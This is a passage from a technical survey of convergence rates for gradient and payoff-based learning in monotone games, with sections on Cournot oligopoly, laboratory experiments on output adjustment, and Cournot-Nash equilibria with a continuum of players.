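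These short steps raise the regret bound. The usual regret proof contains the term $D^2/(2\eta_T)$, which is now of order $T^{3/4}$, and the anchor adds a term of the same order. The bound on the players' summed linearised regret is therefore of order $T^{3/4}$. This is lower than the $T^{4/5}$ bound for Ito and colleagues' any-time method but well above the $\sqrt T$ bound for online gradient descent. Over 10,000 rounds, $T^{3/4}$ is 1,000 and $\sqrt T$ is 100.

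Someone who only wants to compute an equilibrium can use far fewer gradients. With one noisy gradient per round, bringing the residual down to $\epsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\epsilon^4$ gradients. *Dual-Anchor Acceleration Is Near-Optimal for Stochastic Monotone Root-Finding* (Yoon and Loizou, 2026) gives a method that needs about $1/\epsilon^2$, up to logarithmic factors, to make $\|F\|$ that small in problems without constraints. For $\epsilon = 0.01$, that is roughly 10,000 gradients instead of 100 million, ignoring constants. The method fixes the number of iterations in advance and uses most of its samples near the end, because early errors have little effect on the final point. It also evaluates the same random sample at several points, which a firm in a market cannot do because it cannot rerun one day's demand at different prices.

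### Cocoercive games need no extra force

In a cocoercive game, plain noisy gradient play has a restoring force of its own. Without constraints, $F$ is zero at an equilibrium $x^*$, and

$$\mathbb E\|x_{t+1}-x^*\|^2 \le \mathbb E\|x_t-x^*\|^2 - \eta_t(2\lambda-\eta_t)\,\mathbb E\|F(x_t)\|^2 + \eta_t^2\sigma^2.$$

Summing this over rounds bounds the average of $\|F(x_t)\|^2$ but gives little information about the latest round. In April 2026, *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Learning in Co-coercive Games* gave the first last-iterate rate with noise that doesn't vanish at equilibrium. With steps proportional to $t^{-2/3}$, the expected value of $\|F(x_t)\|^2$ falls like $\log t/t^{1/3}$. The result allows the noise variance to grow with the squared size of the actions, as it can when actions are unbounded.

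Tamizholi, Chandak and Singh (2026), in *Optimal Last-Iterate Bounds for Nonexpansive Stochastic Approximation*, sharpened this in November. They restart a noiseless copy of play from the profile reached halfway through. The copy's residual never rises, and only noise from the second half separates it from actual play. The resulting rate depends on the noise:

- If the variance is bounded by a constant, steps of $1/\sqrt t$ give a rate of $\log^2t/\sqrt t$ for the expected squared norm.
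- If the variance grows with the squared size of the actions, the rate is $t^{-1/2+\epsilon}$ for any small $\epsilon>0$, with steps slightly shorter than $1/\sqrt t$.
- If the variance is at most a multiple of $\|F\|^2$, the rate is $t^{-1+\epsilon}$, as good as without noise. This happens when each player updates with probability $q$ and divides an exact gradient by $q$ to make up for the rounds missed.

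Plain gradient play with step sizes that are a power of $t$ cannot do better in any of these cases, up to logarithmic factors. Tamizholi and colleagues constructed the worst-case examples with help from the language models GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

When the noise grows with the actions, longer steps can make the expected value of $\|F\|^2$ diverge. Suppose player 1's cost doesn't depend on their own action, player 2's cost is $x_2^2$, and each observed gradient has an error of $\pm\tau x_1$ with random signs. Player 1's action is then multiplied by $1\pm\eta_t\tau$ every round, so the mean of $x_1^2$ grows by a factor of $1+\eta_t^2\tau^2$. If the squared steps have an infinite sum, this mean grows without limit. The noise in player 2's gradient grows with it, and the expected value of $\|F\|^2$ diverges for steps longer than order $1/\sqrt t$. A few runs with very large actions dominate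 the average, and most runs may still converge.

### A gradient from a single cost

With payoff-only feedback, a player sees the cost of the action they played and nothing else. They can still estimate a slope by playing at random around the action they have in mind. Let that action be a number $x$, and let the player choose $x+\delta z$, where $z$ is $1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The estimate is

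$$\hat g = \frac1\delta\,f(x+\delta z)\,z, \qquad \mathbb E\,\hat g = \frac{f(x+\delta)-f(x-\delta)}{2\delta}.$$

On average this is the slope of the chord between the two possible actions, although the player tries only one of them.

For an action with $n$ coordinates, the player draws $z$ uniformly from the unit sphere and estimates the gradient by $\hat g = \frac n\delta f(x+\delta z)z$. Let $\hat f(x)$ be the average of $f$ over the ball of radius $\delta$ around $x$. By the divergence theorem, the gradient of the integral of $f$ over the ball is the integral of $f$ times the outward normal over its surface. The ratio of surface area to volume is $n/\delta$, so $\mathbb E\,\hat g = \nabla\hat f(x)$.

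In a game, all the players do this at once, so each player estimates the gradient of a cost averaged over everyone's random moves. If the gradients are Lipschitz, the bias is of order $\delta$. But the estimate divides a whole cost by $\delta$, so its mean square is of order $n^2/\delta^2$, and reducing $\delta$ to lower the bias makes the estimate much noisier.

Suppose both bidders in the small auction start from the equilibrium bid of 1, and one experiments with $\delta = 0.1$ while the other keeps bidding 1. A bid of 1.1 costs $-0.4968$ and a bid of 0.9 costs $-0.4966$, so the slope estimates are $-4.97$ and $4.97$. Their average is about $-0.001$, close to the true slope of zero, but each estimate is far from it. With $\delta = 0.01$, the estimates would be about $\pm50$. Comparing both bids against the same rival bid would remove nearly all of this noise, but in actual play the rival's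 bid changes between rounds.

In a strongly monotone game with an interior equilibrium and steps of order $1/t$, the bias contributes order $\delta^2$ to the squared distance from equilibrium, and the noise contributes order $1/(t\delta^2)$. The best choice, $\delta = t^{-1/4}$, gives a squared distance of order $1/\sqrt t$, compared with $1/t$ for noisy gradients. Cutting the squared distance tenfold therefore takes 100 times as many rounds when players learn from payoffs alone, compared with ten times as many when they have noisy gradients.

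### Matching the lower bound in strongly monotone games

In 2018, Bravo and colleagues proved the first convergence rate for learning from payoffs alone, showing that the squared distance to equilibrium shrinks as $T^{-1/3}$. Dmitriy Drusvyatskiy and colleagues improved the rate to $1/\sqrt T$ in 2022. Lin and colleagues reached $n/\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors, with a method that also keeps regret at order $n\sqrt T$ against any opponents when costs are smooth and strongly convex. Ohad Shamir's 2013 lower bounds show that neither rate can be improved by more than logarithmic factors, even for one decision-maker with no opponents, so interaction between players does not worsen these rates.

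The method changes the shape of the random moves. A fixed sphere would stick out of the feasible set near the boundary. Lin and colleagues use a barrier $R$, a convex function that rises to infinity at the edge of the set, such as $-\ln x - \ln(B-x)$ on the interval from 0 to $B$. Its curvature at the current action defines an ellipsoid that always fits inside the set, long where there is room and short where there is not. The player draws moves from this ellipsoid, shrunk further as

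$$A_t = \big(\nabla^2R(x_t) + \eta_t\mu(t+1)I\big)^{-1/2}, \qquad \hat g_t = n\,f(x_t + A_tz_t)\,A_t^{-1}z_t.$$

With $\eta_t$ proportional to $1/\sqrt t$, the moves shrink like $t^{-1/4}$, as in the rough calculation above. Because the costs are smooth and the moves are symmetric, experimenting raises the expected cost by only about the square of the move, or about $1/\sqrt t$ per round, which adds up to order $\sqrt T$. The noise is harmless because $A_t\hat g_t$, measured in the ellipsoid's own units, is no longer than $n$ times the largest cost, however small the moves become.

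Players have to know a lower bound on $\mu$ and an upper bound on the size of their costs. The better rate also doesn't guarantee a better result in short runs. Lin and colleagues simulated 16 Cournot markets for 1,000 rounds, and the new method ended closer to equilibrium than Bravo and colleagues' method in only seven.

### Payoffs alone in monotone games

Under plain monotonicity, players who see only their costs need both a restoring force and random moves. In the method of Tatarenko and Kamgarpour (2020), in *Bandit Learning in Convex Non-Strictly Monotone Games*, each player keeps a mean action $m_t$, draws a point $\zeta_t$ from a normal distribution around it with standard deviation $\delta_t$, and plays the nearest feasible action. If the observed cost is $\hat f_t$, the mean moves against

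$$\hat f_t\,\frac{\zeta_t - m_t}{\delta_t^2} + \varepsilon_t m_t$$

and the player then projects it onto a slightly shrunken action set, so that few draws land outside the true one. The estimate has the same orders of bias and noise as the spherical one.

Convergence requires $\varepsilon_t$ to tend to zero, but slowly enough that $\sum\eta_t\varepsilon_t$ is infinite, while $\sum\eta_t\delta_t$ and $\sum\eta_t^2/\delta_t^2$ stay finite. For example, $\eta_t = t^{-0.76}$, $\delta_t = t^{-0.25}$ and $\varepsilon_t = t^{-0.14}$ satisfy these conditions. The mean actions then converge with probability 1 to the equilibrium closest to the origin. This is because, for any equilibrium $x^*$, the variational inequality of the regularised game and the Minty inequality together give $x^\varepsilon\cdot(x^*-x^\varepsilon)\ge0$, so $x^\varepsilon$ is never longer than $x^*$. In the game with potential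 $\tfrac12(x_1+x_2)^2$, which has a line of equilibria, the mean actions converge to $(0,0)$.

The 2019 version could require players to choose infeasible actions, so it can't be used in live play. The later version keeps every action feasible and has sublinear regret, but its convergence theorem gives no rate.

Dong and colleagues state a convergence rate of $T^{-1/4}$, up to logarithmic factors, with regret of order $T^{3/4}$. Players use the ellipsoidal estimate and choose a convex function $p$ such that, for some $\kappa>0$, $f_i-\kappa p$ is still convex in player $i$'s own action, where $f_i$ is that player's cost. The convergence rate applies to the Bregman divergence of $p$ between the equilibrium and actual play.

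The proof of this result needs $F$ to stay monotone after each player subtracts $\kappa\nabla p$, which convexity in each player's own action doesn't ensure. This condition fails in the game just described, and the theorem can't hold there for a strictly convex $p$, because play would have to converge to every equilibrium at once, which is impossible. The choice of $p$ also matters. For the cost $x^2$ on positive actions, Dong and colleagues suggest $p(x)=x$, but the divergence of a linear function is zero between any two points, so the bound then doesn't restrict play.

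When costs are linear in each player's own action, no useful $p$ exists. Dong and colleagues add a regulariser and prove a rate of $T^{-1/6}$ for the expected value of $F(x_T)\cdot(x_T-x^*)$. Unlike the gap, this measure compares play only with the equilibrium. It is zero at every profile in matching pennies, so the bound is also uninformative there.

### What the opponent's action reveals

Zero-sum matrix games show why payoffs alone can be so uninformative. In a noisy version of matching pennies, suppose player 1's cost each round is either 1 or −1, with mean $2(u-s)v$, where $u$ and $v$ are the two players' probabilities of heads minus ½, and $s$ is a small number that player 1 doesn't know. The equilibrium is $u=s$, $v=0$. When player 2 plays $v=0$, both of player 1's options have an average cost of 0 whatever $s$ is, so player 1 can't learn from its costs how to mix.

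If player 1 also sees which side player 2 showed, player 1 can estimate $s$ even if player 2 stays at equilibrium. The mean cost when both coins are heads is $\tfrac12-s$, so player 1 can average the costs from those rounds and estimate $s$ with an error that falls like one over the square root of the number of such rounds.

Côme Fiegel and colleagues proved a lower bound for players who see only their own costs and do not communicate. When the strategies actually played must converge, the gap cannot in general fall faster than $T^{-1/4}$, whereas average play can reach a rate of $1/\sqrt T$.

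### The rates side by side

The rates below are for different quantities. For example, a rate of $1/\sqrt t$ for the squared norm of $F$ corresponds to $t^{-1/4}$ for the norm itself. The table leaves out logarithmic factors.

| Game | Feedback | Last-iterate rate | What the rate measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly monotone | Noisy gradient | $1/t$ | Squared distance to equilibrium | Jordan and colleagues |
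| Cocoercive, no constraints | Noisy gradient, variance growing with actions | $t^{-1/3}$ | Squared norm of $F$ | *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Learning in Co-coercive Games* |
| Cocoercive, no constraints | Noisy gradient, variance growing with actions | $t^{-1/2+\epsilon}$ | Squared norm of $F$ | Tamizholi and colleagues |
| Cocoercive, no constraints | Noisy gradient, bounded variance | $t^{-1/2}$ | Squared norm of $F$ | Tamizholi and colleagues |
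| Monotone, known horizon | Noisy gradient | $T^{-1/4}$ | Gap | Ito and colleagues |
| Monotone, any time | Noisy gradient | $t^{-1/5}$ | Gap | Ito and colleagues |
| Monotone, any time | Noisy gradient | $t^{-1/4}$ | Natural residual; gap on compact sets | Kim and Alacaoglu |
| Strongly monotone | Own cost only | $n/\sqrt T$ | Squared distance to equilibrium | Lin and colleagues |
| Monotone | Own cost only | Converges, no rate | Distance to the equilibrium nearest the origin | Tatarenko and Kamgarpour |
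| Monotone even after subtracting $\kappa\nabla p$ | Own cost only | $T^{-1/4}$ | Bregman divergence of $p$ | Dong and colleagues |
| Monotone, linear costs | Own cost only | $T^{-1/6}$ | $F(x_T)\cdot(x_T-x^*)$ | Dong and colleagues |
| Zero-sum matrix | Own cost only | No faster than $T^{-1/4}$ | Gap | Fiegel and colleagues |

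## Cournot oligopoly with a finite number of firms

Antoine Augustin Cournot's 1838 model of competing producers is the standard economic example of a game with continuous actions. In it, $N$ firms sell the same good. Firm $i$ chooses an output $x_i$ between 0 and its capacity, and total output $Q = \sum_j x_j$ determines the price through a decreasing function $P(Q)$, the inverse demand. If $C_i$ is the firm's production cost, then

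$$f_i(x) = C_i(x_i) - P(Q)\,x_i, \qquad F_i(x) = C_i'(x_i) - P(Q) - x_iP'(Q).$$

The gradient is the cost of one more unit, minus the price it fetches, plus the revenue the firm loses because the extra unit lowers the price of all its other units. The variational inequality asks for outputs $x^*$ with

$$\sum_i \big(C_i'(x_i^*) - P(Q^*) - x_i^*P'(Q^*)\big)(x_i - x_i^*) \ge 0 \quad\text{for all feasible } x.$$

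Therefore $F_i(x^*) = 0$ for any firm that produces a positive amount below its capacity. If a firm produces nothing, even its first unit would cost at least the market price.

The small auction from earlier is a Cournot game in which the bids are the outputs, the unit cost is 1, and the inverse demand is $4.5/(1+Q)$.

### What curved demand does to the potential

The effect of firm $j$'s output on firm $i$'s marginal cost, and the reverse effect, are

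$$\frac{\partial F_i}{\partial x_j} = -P' - x_iP'', \qquad \frac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i} = -P' - x_jP''.$$

With linear demand $P = a - bQ$, both equal $b$, and the game has the exact potential

$$\Phi(x) = \sum_i C_i(x_i) - aQ + \frac b2\Big(Q^2 + \sum_i x_i^2\Big).$$

With curved demand, the two cross-effects differ whenever the firms' outputs differ. Weights generally cannot make them equal at all output levels. When two firms produce the same amount, their cross-effects are equal, so the weights must also be equal unless both effects are zero. But equal weights leave the effects unequal when the outputs differ.

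Strong curvature can destroy monotonicity too. Suppose two firms with no production costs and capacities of ½ face $P = 1 - Q^8$. Each firm's cost is convex in its own output. But when only firm 1 produces, the Jacobian is a positive multiple of

$$\begin{pmatrix} 9 & 8\\ 1 & 2\end{pmatrix},$$

whose symmetric part has a negative eigenvalue. Rosen's weights would have to favour firm 2 here, and firm 1 when only firm 2 produces, so no fixed weights work.

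Monderer and Shapley found a weaker kind of potential for firms with the same constant unit cost $c$. In cost form it is

$$\Psi(x) = -x_1x_2\cdots x_N\,\big(P(Q) - c\big).$$

If firm $i$ alone changes its output, $\Psi$ changes by the change in $f_i$ times the product of the other firms' outputs. If those outputs are positive, the two changes have the same sign, so $\Psi$ is an ordinal potential. An ordinal potential has to match only the sign of each player's marginal payoff, as Yildiz (2024) notes in lecture slides also titled *Potential Games*. Firms that improve one at a time therefore never cycle, whatever the shape of demand.

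For simultaneous gradient play the guarantee is much weaker. In continuous time, away from the boundary,

$$\frac{d\Psi}{dt} = -\sum_i\Big(\prod_{j\ne i}x_j\Big)F_i(x)^2.$$

So $\Psi$ falls, but the products can make it fall arbitrarily slowly. With ten firms producing 0.1 each, each product of nine outputs is $10^{-9}$. If two firms produce nothing, $\Psi$ is flat in almost every direction, even where other firms could gain a lot by changing their output. With discrete steps, $\Psi$ can also rise when several firms change their output at once.

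### Best reply against gradient play

Cournot himself proposed a learning rule, in which each firm plays its best reply to the others' previous outputs. With linear demand and constant unit costs $c_i$, the best reply is $r_i = (a - c_i - bQ_{-i})/(2b)$, where $Q_{-i}$ is the others' total. If all firms do this at once, and nobody hits a limit, the deviation of total output from its equilibrium value is multiplied each round by

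$$-\frac{N-1}{2}.$$

With two firms, the deviation halves and changes sign at each step. With three, it keeps changing sign but stays the same size, and with four or more, it grows until some firms stop producing. Theocharis published this result in 1960, and economists have argued about it since because it suggests that ordinary markets with a handful of firms should be unstable.

Gradient play behaves differently. The Jacobian is $b(I + \mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top)$, where $\mathbf 1$ is the column of ones. Its eigenvalues are $(N+1)b$ for movements of total output and $b$ for shifts of output between firms, which *Towards Performatively Stable Equilibria in Decision-Dependent Games for Arbitrary Data Distribution Maps* (2025) also derives for a Cournot game between countries. A step of size $\eta$ multiplies the two kinds of deviation by $1 - \eta(N+1)b$ and $1 - \eta b$. Both factors lie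 strictly between $-1$ and 1 exactly when

$$\eta < \frac{2}{(N+1)b}.$$

With ten firms and $b = 1$, the step-size limit is about 0.18. The general bound for strongly monotone games, $2\mu/L^2$, is only 0.017. It is smaller because it also covers games whose gradient dynamics rotate, which doesn't happen here because this game has a potential.

As in the ring of three firms, moving to the best reply is a gradient step. Because $F_i = 2b(x_i - r_i)$, the step size here is $1/(2b)$, and moving a share $\beta$ of the way is a step of size $\beta/(2b)$. Theocharis's instability comes from steps that are too long.

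| Firms | Total deviation multiplied by, under best reply | Gradient steps converge below ($b = 1$) | Share of the way to best reply must stay below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 3 | −1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 4 | −1.5 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 10 | −4.5 | 0.18 | 0.36 |

Rising marginal costs also help full best replies converge. If every $C_i'' = k$, the best-reply factor shrinks to $-(N-1)b/(2b+k)$, so they converge when $k > (N-3)b$.

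The limit on the step size depends on $N$ and $b$, which a firm may not know. *An Adaptive Linesearch-free Method for Monotone Variational Inequalities under Local Lipschitz Continuity* (Ou, Themelis and Latafat, 2026) sets the step size from how much $F$ changed over the last move, so it needs neither constant. But the calculation uses the whole gradient field, so it suits an analyst computing the equilibrium better than a firm that sees only its own slope.

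### A price that cannot fall below zero

Linear demand gives negative prices when output is large enough, so many models stop the price at zero. Shi and Zhang (2019), in *No-Regret Learning in Cournot Games*, show that this small change breaks monotonicity. Their example has four firms with unit cost 0.05 and $P(Q) = \max(1-Q, 0)$. The gradient is

$$F_i(x) = \begin{cases} Q + x_i - 0.95 & \text{if } Q < 1,\\ 0.05 & \text{if } Q > 1.\end{cases}$$

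They compare the outputs $x = (0.2082, 0.2273, 0.1988, 0.2169)$, which total 0.85, with $x' = (0.3506, 0.3279, 0.0456, 0.4439)$, which total 1.17. The firms' marginal costs are between 0.10 and 0.13 at $x$, but all are 0.05 at $x'$, because the price is already zero and another unit cannot lower it. Monotonicity requires $(F(x) - F(x'))\cdot(x - x')$ to be at least zero, but here it is about $-0.024$.

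Each firm's profit is no longer concave in its own output, although Shi and Zhang say it is. If the other three firms produce 0.19 each, the price reaches zero when the fourth produces 0.43. The slope of the fourth firm's cost (its negative profit) is $0.05 + 0.43 = 0.48$ just below that output and 0.05 just above it. A convex function's slope never falls, so the cost is not convex. It is $-0.0165$ at an output of 0.33, $0.0215$ at 0.43 and $0.0265$ at 0.53, and convexity would require the middle value to be at most the average of the outer two, which is 0.005.

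The game is not monotone, but its unique equilibrium, $x^* = (0.19, 0.19, 0.19, 0.19)$ with a price of 0.24, is globally variationally stable. Where the price is positive, $F(x)\cdot(x-x^*)$ is at least $\|x-x^*\|^2$. Where the price is zero, the product equals $0.05\,(Q - 0.76)$, which is at least 0.012.

Expanding the square, as in the earlier convergence proofs, shows that gradient play with any constant step below 0.4 moves closer to $x^*$ in every round. It can be slow at first because each firm cuts output by only $0.05\eta$ a round when the price is zero. In Shi and Zhang's simulations, mirror descent converges with and without the floor, but more slowly with it.

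### Does low regret make firms settle?

Shi and Zhang state that, whatever learning rules the firms use, actual outputs converge in measure to the equilibrium whenever every firm's regret grows more slowly than $T$. They state this for any concave decreasing demand curve that stops at zero and any convex increasing costs. They give rates of $T^{-1/2}$ for firms that see gradients and $T^{-1/4}$ for firms that see only profits.

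Convergence in measure means that, for every $\varepsilon > 0$, the share of rounds in which play is further than $\varepsilon$ from equilibrium tends to zero. There can still be infinitely many such rounds. For example, a firm could shut down in rounds 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, which is only six times in the first million rounds. The periods away from equilibrium may even get longer, provided that their share of all rounds tends to zero. Convergence in measure therefore doesn't guarantee that play is near equilibrium in any particular round, however late.

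Even this weaker claim fails for regret in general. The proof assumes that a firm would do at least as well by always producing the average of its best replies as by playing the best reply in every round, but in fact playing the best reply in every round does at least as well. In the linear duopoly described earlier, two firms that keep swapping outputs of $d$ above and $d$ below equilibrium have no regret, yet they never settle.

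Low linearised regret does rule this out, by the argument already given for strictly monotone games. With linear demand, the game is strongly monotone with constant $b$, so the argument also gives a rate. If $R$ is the firms' summed linearised regret, they are further than $\varepsilon$ from equilibrium in at most a fraction $R/(b\varepsilon^2T)$ of rounds. For online gradient descent, the argument also covers the four firms with a price floor, because the two lower bounds on $F(x)\cdot(x-x^*)$ given above apply there and the $\sqrt T$ bound on $R$ does not need convex costs.

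### How people adjust their output

Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2002) tested Theocharis's prediction experimentally in *Stability of the Cournot Process*. 48 participants played in fixed groups of four for 40 rounds, with a price of $\max(100 - Q, 0)$ and a unit cost of 1. At equilibrium each firm produces 19.8, for a total of 79.2. After each round, participants saw the price and the others' total output, and they could use a calculator to find their best reply. If everyone had always played that best reply, total output would eventually have alternated between 0 and 198.

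In the six groups where everyone could adjust every round, total output became more stable. Its standard deviation over time fell from 13.6 in the first half to 8.2 in the second, and it averaged 84 over the last 20 rounds. In six other groups, a lottery stopped each participant from adjusting in a third of the rounds, which in theory makes best-reply play converge. Total output in these groups averaged 83, which was not significantly different.

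Participants moved exactly to their best reply only about 5% of the time. In a regression for the groups without the lottery, participants closed about 43% of the distance to their best reply and also moved towards the average output of the other firms, with a weight of about 32%. With the lottery, the weights were 26% and 15%. Since $b = 1$, the weights on the best reply correspond to gradient steps of 0.21 and 0.13, well below the limit of 0.4 for four firms. Moving towards the average makes the firms' outputs more alike but leaves total output unchanged, so it cannot cause or remove the instability.

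In the aggregate, this looks like gradient play with moderate steps, but individuals fit the pattern less closely. In 22% of decisions without the lottery, and 26% with it, participants moved away from their best reply or moved when they were already at it. Linear demand also makes it impossible to tell whether people follow the gradient of their payoff or move part of the way to their best reply, because the gradient is proportional to the distance from the best reply.

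Huck and colleagues could not explain why their result differs from that of a 1998 experiment by Cox and Walker, in which pairs of firms converged to an equilibrium that is stable under best replies and almost never came near an unstable one. Step size is one possible explanation. A two-firm equilibrium is unstable under best replies when $s_1s_2 > 1$, where $s_i$ is the amount by which firm $i$'s best reply falls when its rival produces one more unit. The determinant of the Jacobian is then negative, so the equilibrium is a saddle and gradient play leaves it at every step size, whereas small steps can remove the instability that Theocharis found.

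What people can see also changes what they do. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (1997), in *Learning in Cournot Oligopoly*, used the same market with the lottery and varied the information given to 120 participants, 24 in each treatment. (The first row below appears to be the same data as the lottery groups above.)

| What participants knew, besides their own profit | Average total output, last 20 rounds |
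|---|---|
| Demand and costs; the others' total output | 82.6 |
| Demand and costs; each rival's output and profit | 91.6 |
| Nothing | 93.6 |
| That price falls with total output; each rival's output and profit | 96.4 |
| Each rival's output and profit only | 138.9 |

The competitive output, at which price equals unit cost, is 99. Imitating the most profitable firm leads to this output, because the largest producer earns the most whenever price exceeds unit cost. Participants who could see their rivals' profits produced more, and some of them copied the most profitable firm, which is not gradient play. In the last row, average output was so high that the price was usually zero. No group managed to collude, which would have meant a total output of 49.5.

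### Learning the demand curve at the same time

A firm needs its marginal cost, its output, the price and the slope of demand to compute its gradient. With linear demand, the gradient is $c_i - p + bx_i$, where $p$ is the observed price. With curved demand, the slope changes with total output, so the firm needs either the whole demand curve or a local estimate of its slope.

Estimating the slope of the price from experience is risky when all firms are adjusting their output. Huck and colleagues simulated firms that repeat a change in output if profit rose after it and reverse it if profit fell. Output drifted down to about 14.4 per firm, close to the collusive 12.4. Suppose all $N$ firms cut output by one unit together. The price rises by $Nb$, and a firm that attributes the whole rise to its own cut acts as if the slope were $Nb$ instead of $b$. If every firm then sets $c - p + Nbx_i = 0$,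 each produces an equal share of the monopoly output, so they reach the collusive outcome without intending to. A firm avoids this error if it varies its output at random, independently of its rivals, and regresses the price on its own output.

Jiang, Shanbhag and Meyn (2011), in *Learning equilibria in constrained Nash-Cournot games with misspecified demand functions*, study firms that know the intercept $a$ and everyone's costs but not the true slope $b^*$, and cannot see total output. Firm $i$ holds a belief $b_i$, works out what everyone would produce if that belief were true, and corrects the belief when the observed price differs from its forecast. The combined problem of finding outputs and beliefs is no longer monotone and can have several solutions.

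An example with two firms, no production costs, $a = 3$ and a true slope of $b^* = 1$ shows how wrong beliefs can persist. In equilibrium, each firm produces one unit and the price is 1. Suppose firm 1 believes the slope is ⅔ and firm 2 believes it is 2. Firm 1 produces 1.5 and expects its rival to do the same, so it forecasts a price of $3 - \tfrac23\cdot3 = 1$. Firm 2 produces 0.5, expects the same from its rival, and forecasts $3 - 2\cdot1 = 1$. Actual total output is 2 and the price is 1. Both price forecasts are correct, so neither firm revises its belief. Jiang and colleagues prove convergence to the true equilibrium when all firms start from the same beliefs, which rules out such offsetting errors. However, independent competitors have no obvious way to coordinate their initial beliefs.

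The difficulty disappears if the data on demand come from outside the game. Jiang, Shanbhag and Meyn (2013), in *Distributed computation of equilibria in misspecified convex stochastic Nash games*, let each player take one noisy gradient step on its action and another on its estimate of the unknown parameter, using separately collected observations. In strongly monotone games, the mean squared distance to equilibrium still falls at the rate $1/T$, the same as when the parameter is known, but with a larger constant. The method requires players to observe one another's actions.

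Firms can learn even without knowing that they have rivals. *Learning under Opponent Unawareness in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Games* (Chu, Gao and Zhang, 2026) studies a market where the price adjusts gradually to output. Each firm uses least squares to predict next period's price from the current price and its own output, and randomly varies its output by amounts that shrink over time. This model omits rivals' output, but the fitted coefficients reflect the rivals' behaviour, so the firm ends up playing a noisy best reply to their previous strategies. If best-reply play is stable, the firms' strategies converge to equilibrium with probability 1, at a rate of up to $t^{-1/4}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. When the equilibrium is not globally stable, simulated play can keep oscillating.

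In simulations of two-firm markets, firms earned less while learning than they would have at equilibrium, and publishing total output sped up convergence considerably. Knowing the total helps a firm work out its best reply without showing it which rival to copy.

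## Cournot-Nash equilibria in a continuum of players

In a market with many firms, each firm's output barely moves the price. In the limit of a continuum of players, no single player can change anyone else's cost, and only the distribution of everybody's actions matters. Andreu Mas-Colell proposed the standard model in 1984, and *Remarks on existence and uniqueness of Cournot-Nash equilibria in the non-potential case* (Blanchet and Carlier, 2014) restates it for players who minimise costs.

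Players differ in their type $x$, which lies in a compact set $X$ and has a fixed distribution $\mu$. (Here $\mu$ is not a strong monotonicity constant.) Each player chooses an action $y$ from a compact set $Y$, and $\nu$ denotes the resulting distribution of actions. A player of type $x$ pays $C(x, y, [\nu])$. A joint distribution $\gamma$ of types and actions, with type marginal $\mu$ and action marginal $\nu$, is a Cournot-Nash equilibrium if

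$$\gamma\Big(\big\{(x,y) : C(x,y,[\nu]) = \min_{z\in Y} C(x,z,[\nu])\big\}\Big) = 1.$$

In equilibrium, almost every player's action minimizes the cost function for their type, given what everybody does. Players of the same type may choose different actions. The equilibrium is pure if they never do.

Blanchet and Carlier give the example of young academics choosing a research field, who face competition in a fashionable field and risk in a novel one. In *A note on Cournot-Nash equilibria and Optimal Transport between unequal dimensions*, physicians choose a city for their practice. They dislike commuting and competitors but want colleagues nearby.

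Suppose that a continuum of producers supplies one good, that type $x$ makes the quantity $y$ at cost $c(x,y)$, and that the price $P(Q)$ depends on the mean output $Q$. A producer's net cost is $c(x,y) - P(Q)\,y$. Since it cannot affect $Q$, it expands until its marginal cost equals the price. Despite the name Cournot-Nash, this condition lacks the term $-x_iP'(Q)$, through which a firm in a Cournot market with a few firms allows for its own effect on the price. In the experimental market described earlier, a continuum would produce the competitive output of 99, compared with 79.2 for four firms in equilibrium.

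### The variational form

Let $\Gamma$ be the set of joint distributions whose type marginal is $\mu$. Then $\gamma^*$, with action marginal $\nu^*$, is an equilibrium exactly when

$$\int C(x,y,[\nu^*])\; d(\gamma - \gamma^*)(x,y) \ge 0 \quad\text{for every } \gamma\in\Gamma.$$

At an equilibrium, $\gamma^*$ assigns each type only cost-minimizing actions given $\nu^*$, so no other $\gamma$ has a lower average cost at the same $\nu^*$. Conversely, if the inequality holds, the average cost of $\gamma^*$ is no higher than that of a $\gamma$ that gives every type a cost-minimizing action. Since no type can have a cost below its minimum, almost every player incurs its minimum cost under $\gamma^*$.

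The cost function replaces the gradient field of the finite-player variational inequality. The cost need not be convex in $y$, because the integral is linear in $\gamma$ for fixed $\nu^*$.

### Existence, and why congestion breaks the proof

Mas-Colell's existence theorem assumes that $C$ is continuous in $x$ and $y$, and that a small change in $\nu$ changes $C$ by a small amount, uniformly in $x$ and $y$. Two distributions are close if every continuous function has nearly the same average under both. For each $\gamma$ in $\Gamma$, the joint distributions in which almost every player best-responds to $\gamma$'s action marginal form a convex set that depends on $\gamma$ with a closed graph. By Ky Fan's fixed-point theorem, some $\gamma$ belongs to its own set, and this $\gamma$ is an equilibrium.

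Blanchet and Carlier object that the continuity assumption rules out local congestion, where the cost of an action $y$ depends on the density $\nu(y)$ of players at that action. For example, if the players spread evenly over every other one of $2n$ equal strips of $[0,1]$, their density is 2 on the occupied strips and 0 on the empty ones. As $n$ grows, this distribution approaches the uniform one, whose density is 1. If an action's cost equals the density there, the cost is always 2 or 0, so it never approaches 1. A distribution that puts positive mass on a single action has no density there.

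### Separable costs and optimal transport

To deal with congestion, Blanchet and Carlier restrict the model to separable costs,

$$C(x,y,[\nu]) = c(x,y) + \mathcal V[\nu](y),$$

in which the effect of the crowd is the same for every type. This makes part of the problem a standard one. In optimal transport, the task is to match a distribution $\mu$ with a distribution $\nu$ as cheaply as possible when pairing $x$ with $y$ costs $c(x,y)$. Every equilibrium solves this task for its own $\nu$. If $\eta$ is another joint distribution with the same two marginals as $\gamma^*$, both have the same average of $\mathcal V[\nu^*]$, and the variational inequality reduces to

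$$\int c\; d\eta \ge \int c\; d\gamma^*.$$

Selfish players sort themselves among the chosen actions at the lowest total matching cost, but the distribution of actions may still be inefficient.

The remaining unknown is $\nu$. If types and actions are numbers, $\mu$ has a density, and the mixed derivative $\partial^2c/\partial x\,\partial y$ is negative, then higher types take higher actions, so the equilibrium is pure and $\nu$ determines it. For example, with $c = \tfrac12(x-y)^2$, the player at the 30th percentile of types takes the action at the 30th percentile of actions.

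### When the game has a potential

Blanchet and Carlier's main case combines congestion with an average over pairs of players:

$$\mathcal V[\nu](y) = f(y,\nu(y)) + \int \phi(y,z)\,d\nu(z),$$

where $f$ increases with the density and $\phi(y,z)$ is the effect on a player at $y$ of players at $z$. The natural candidate for a potential is

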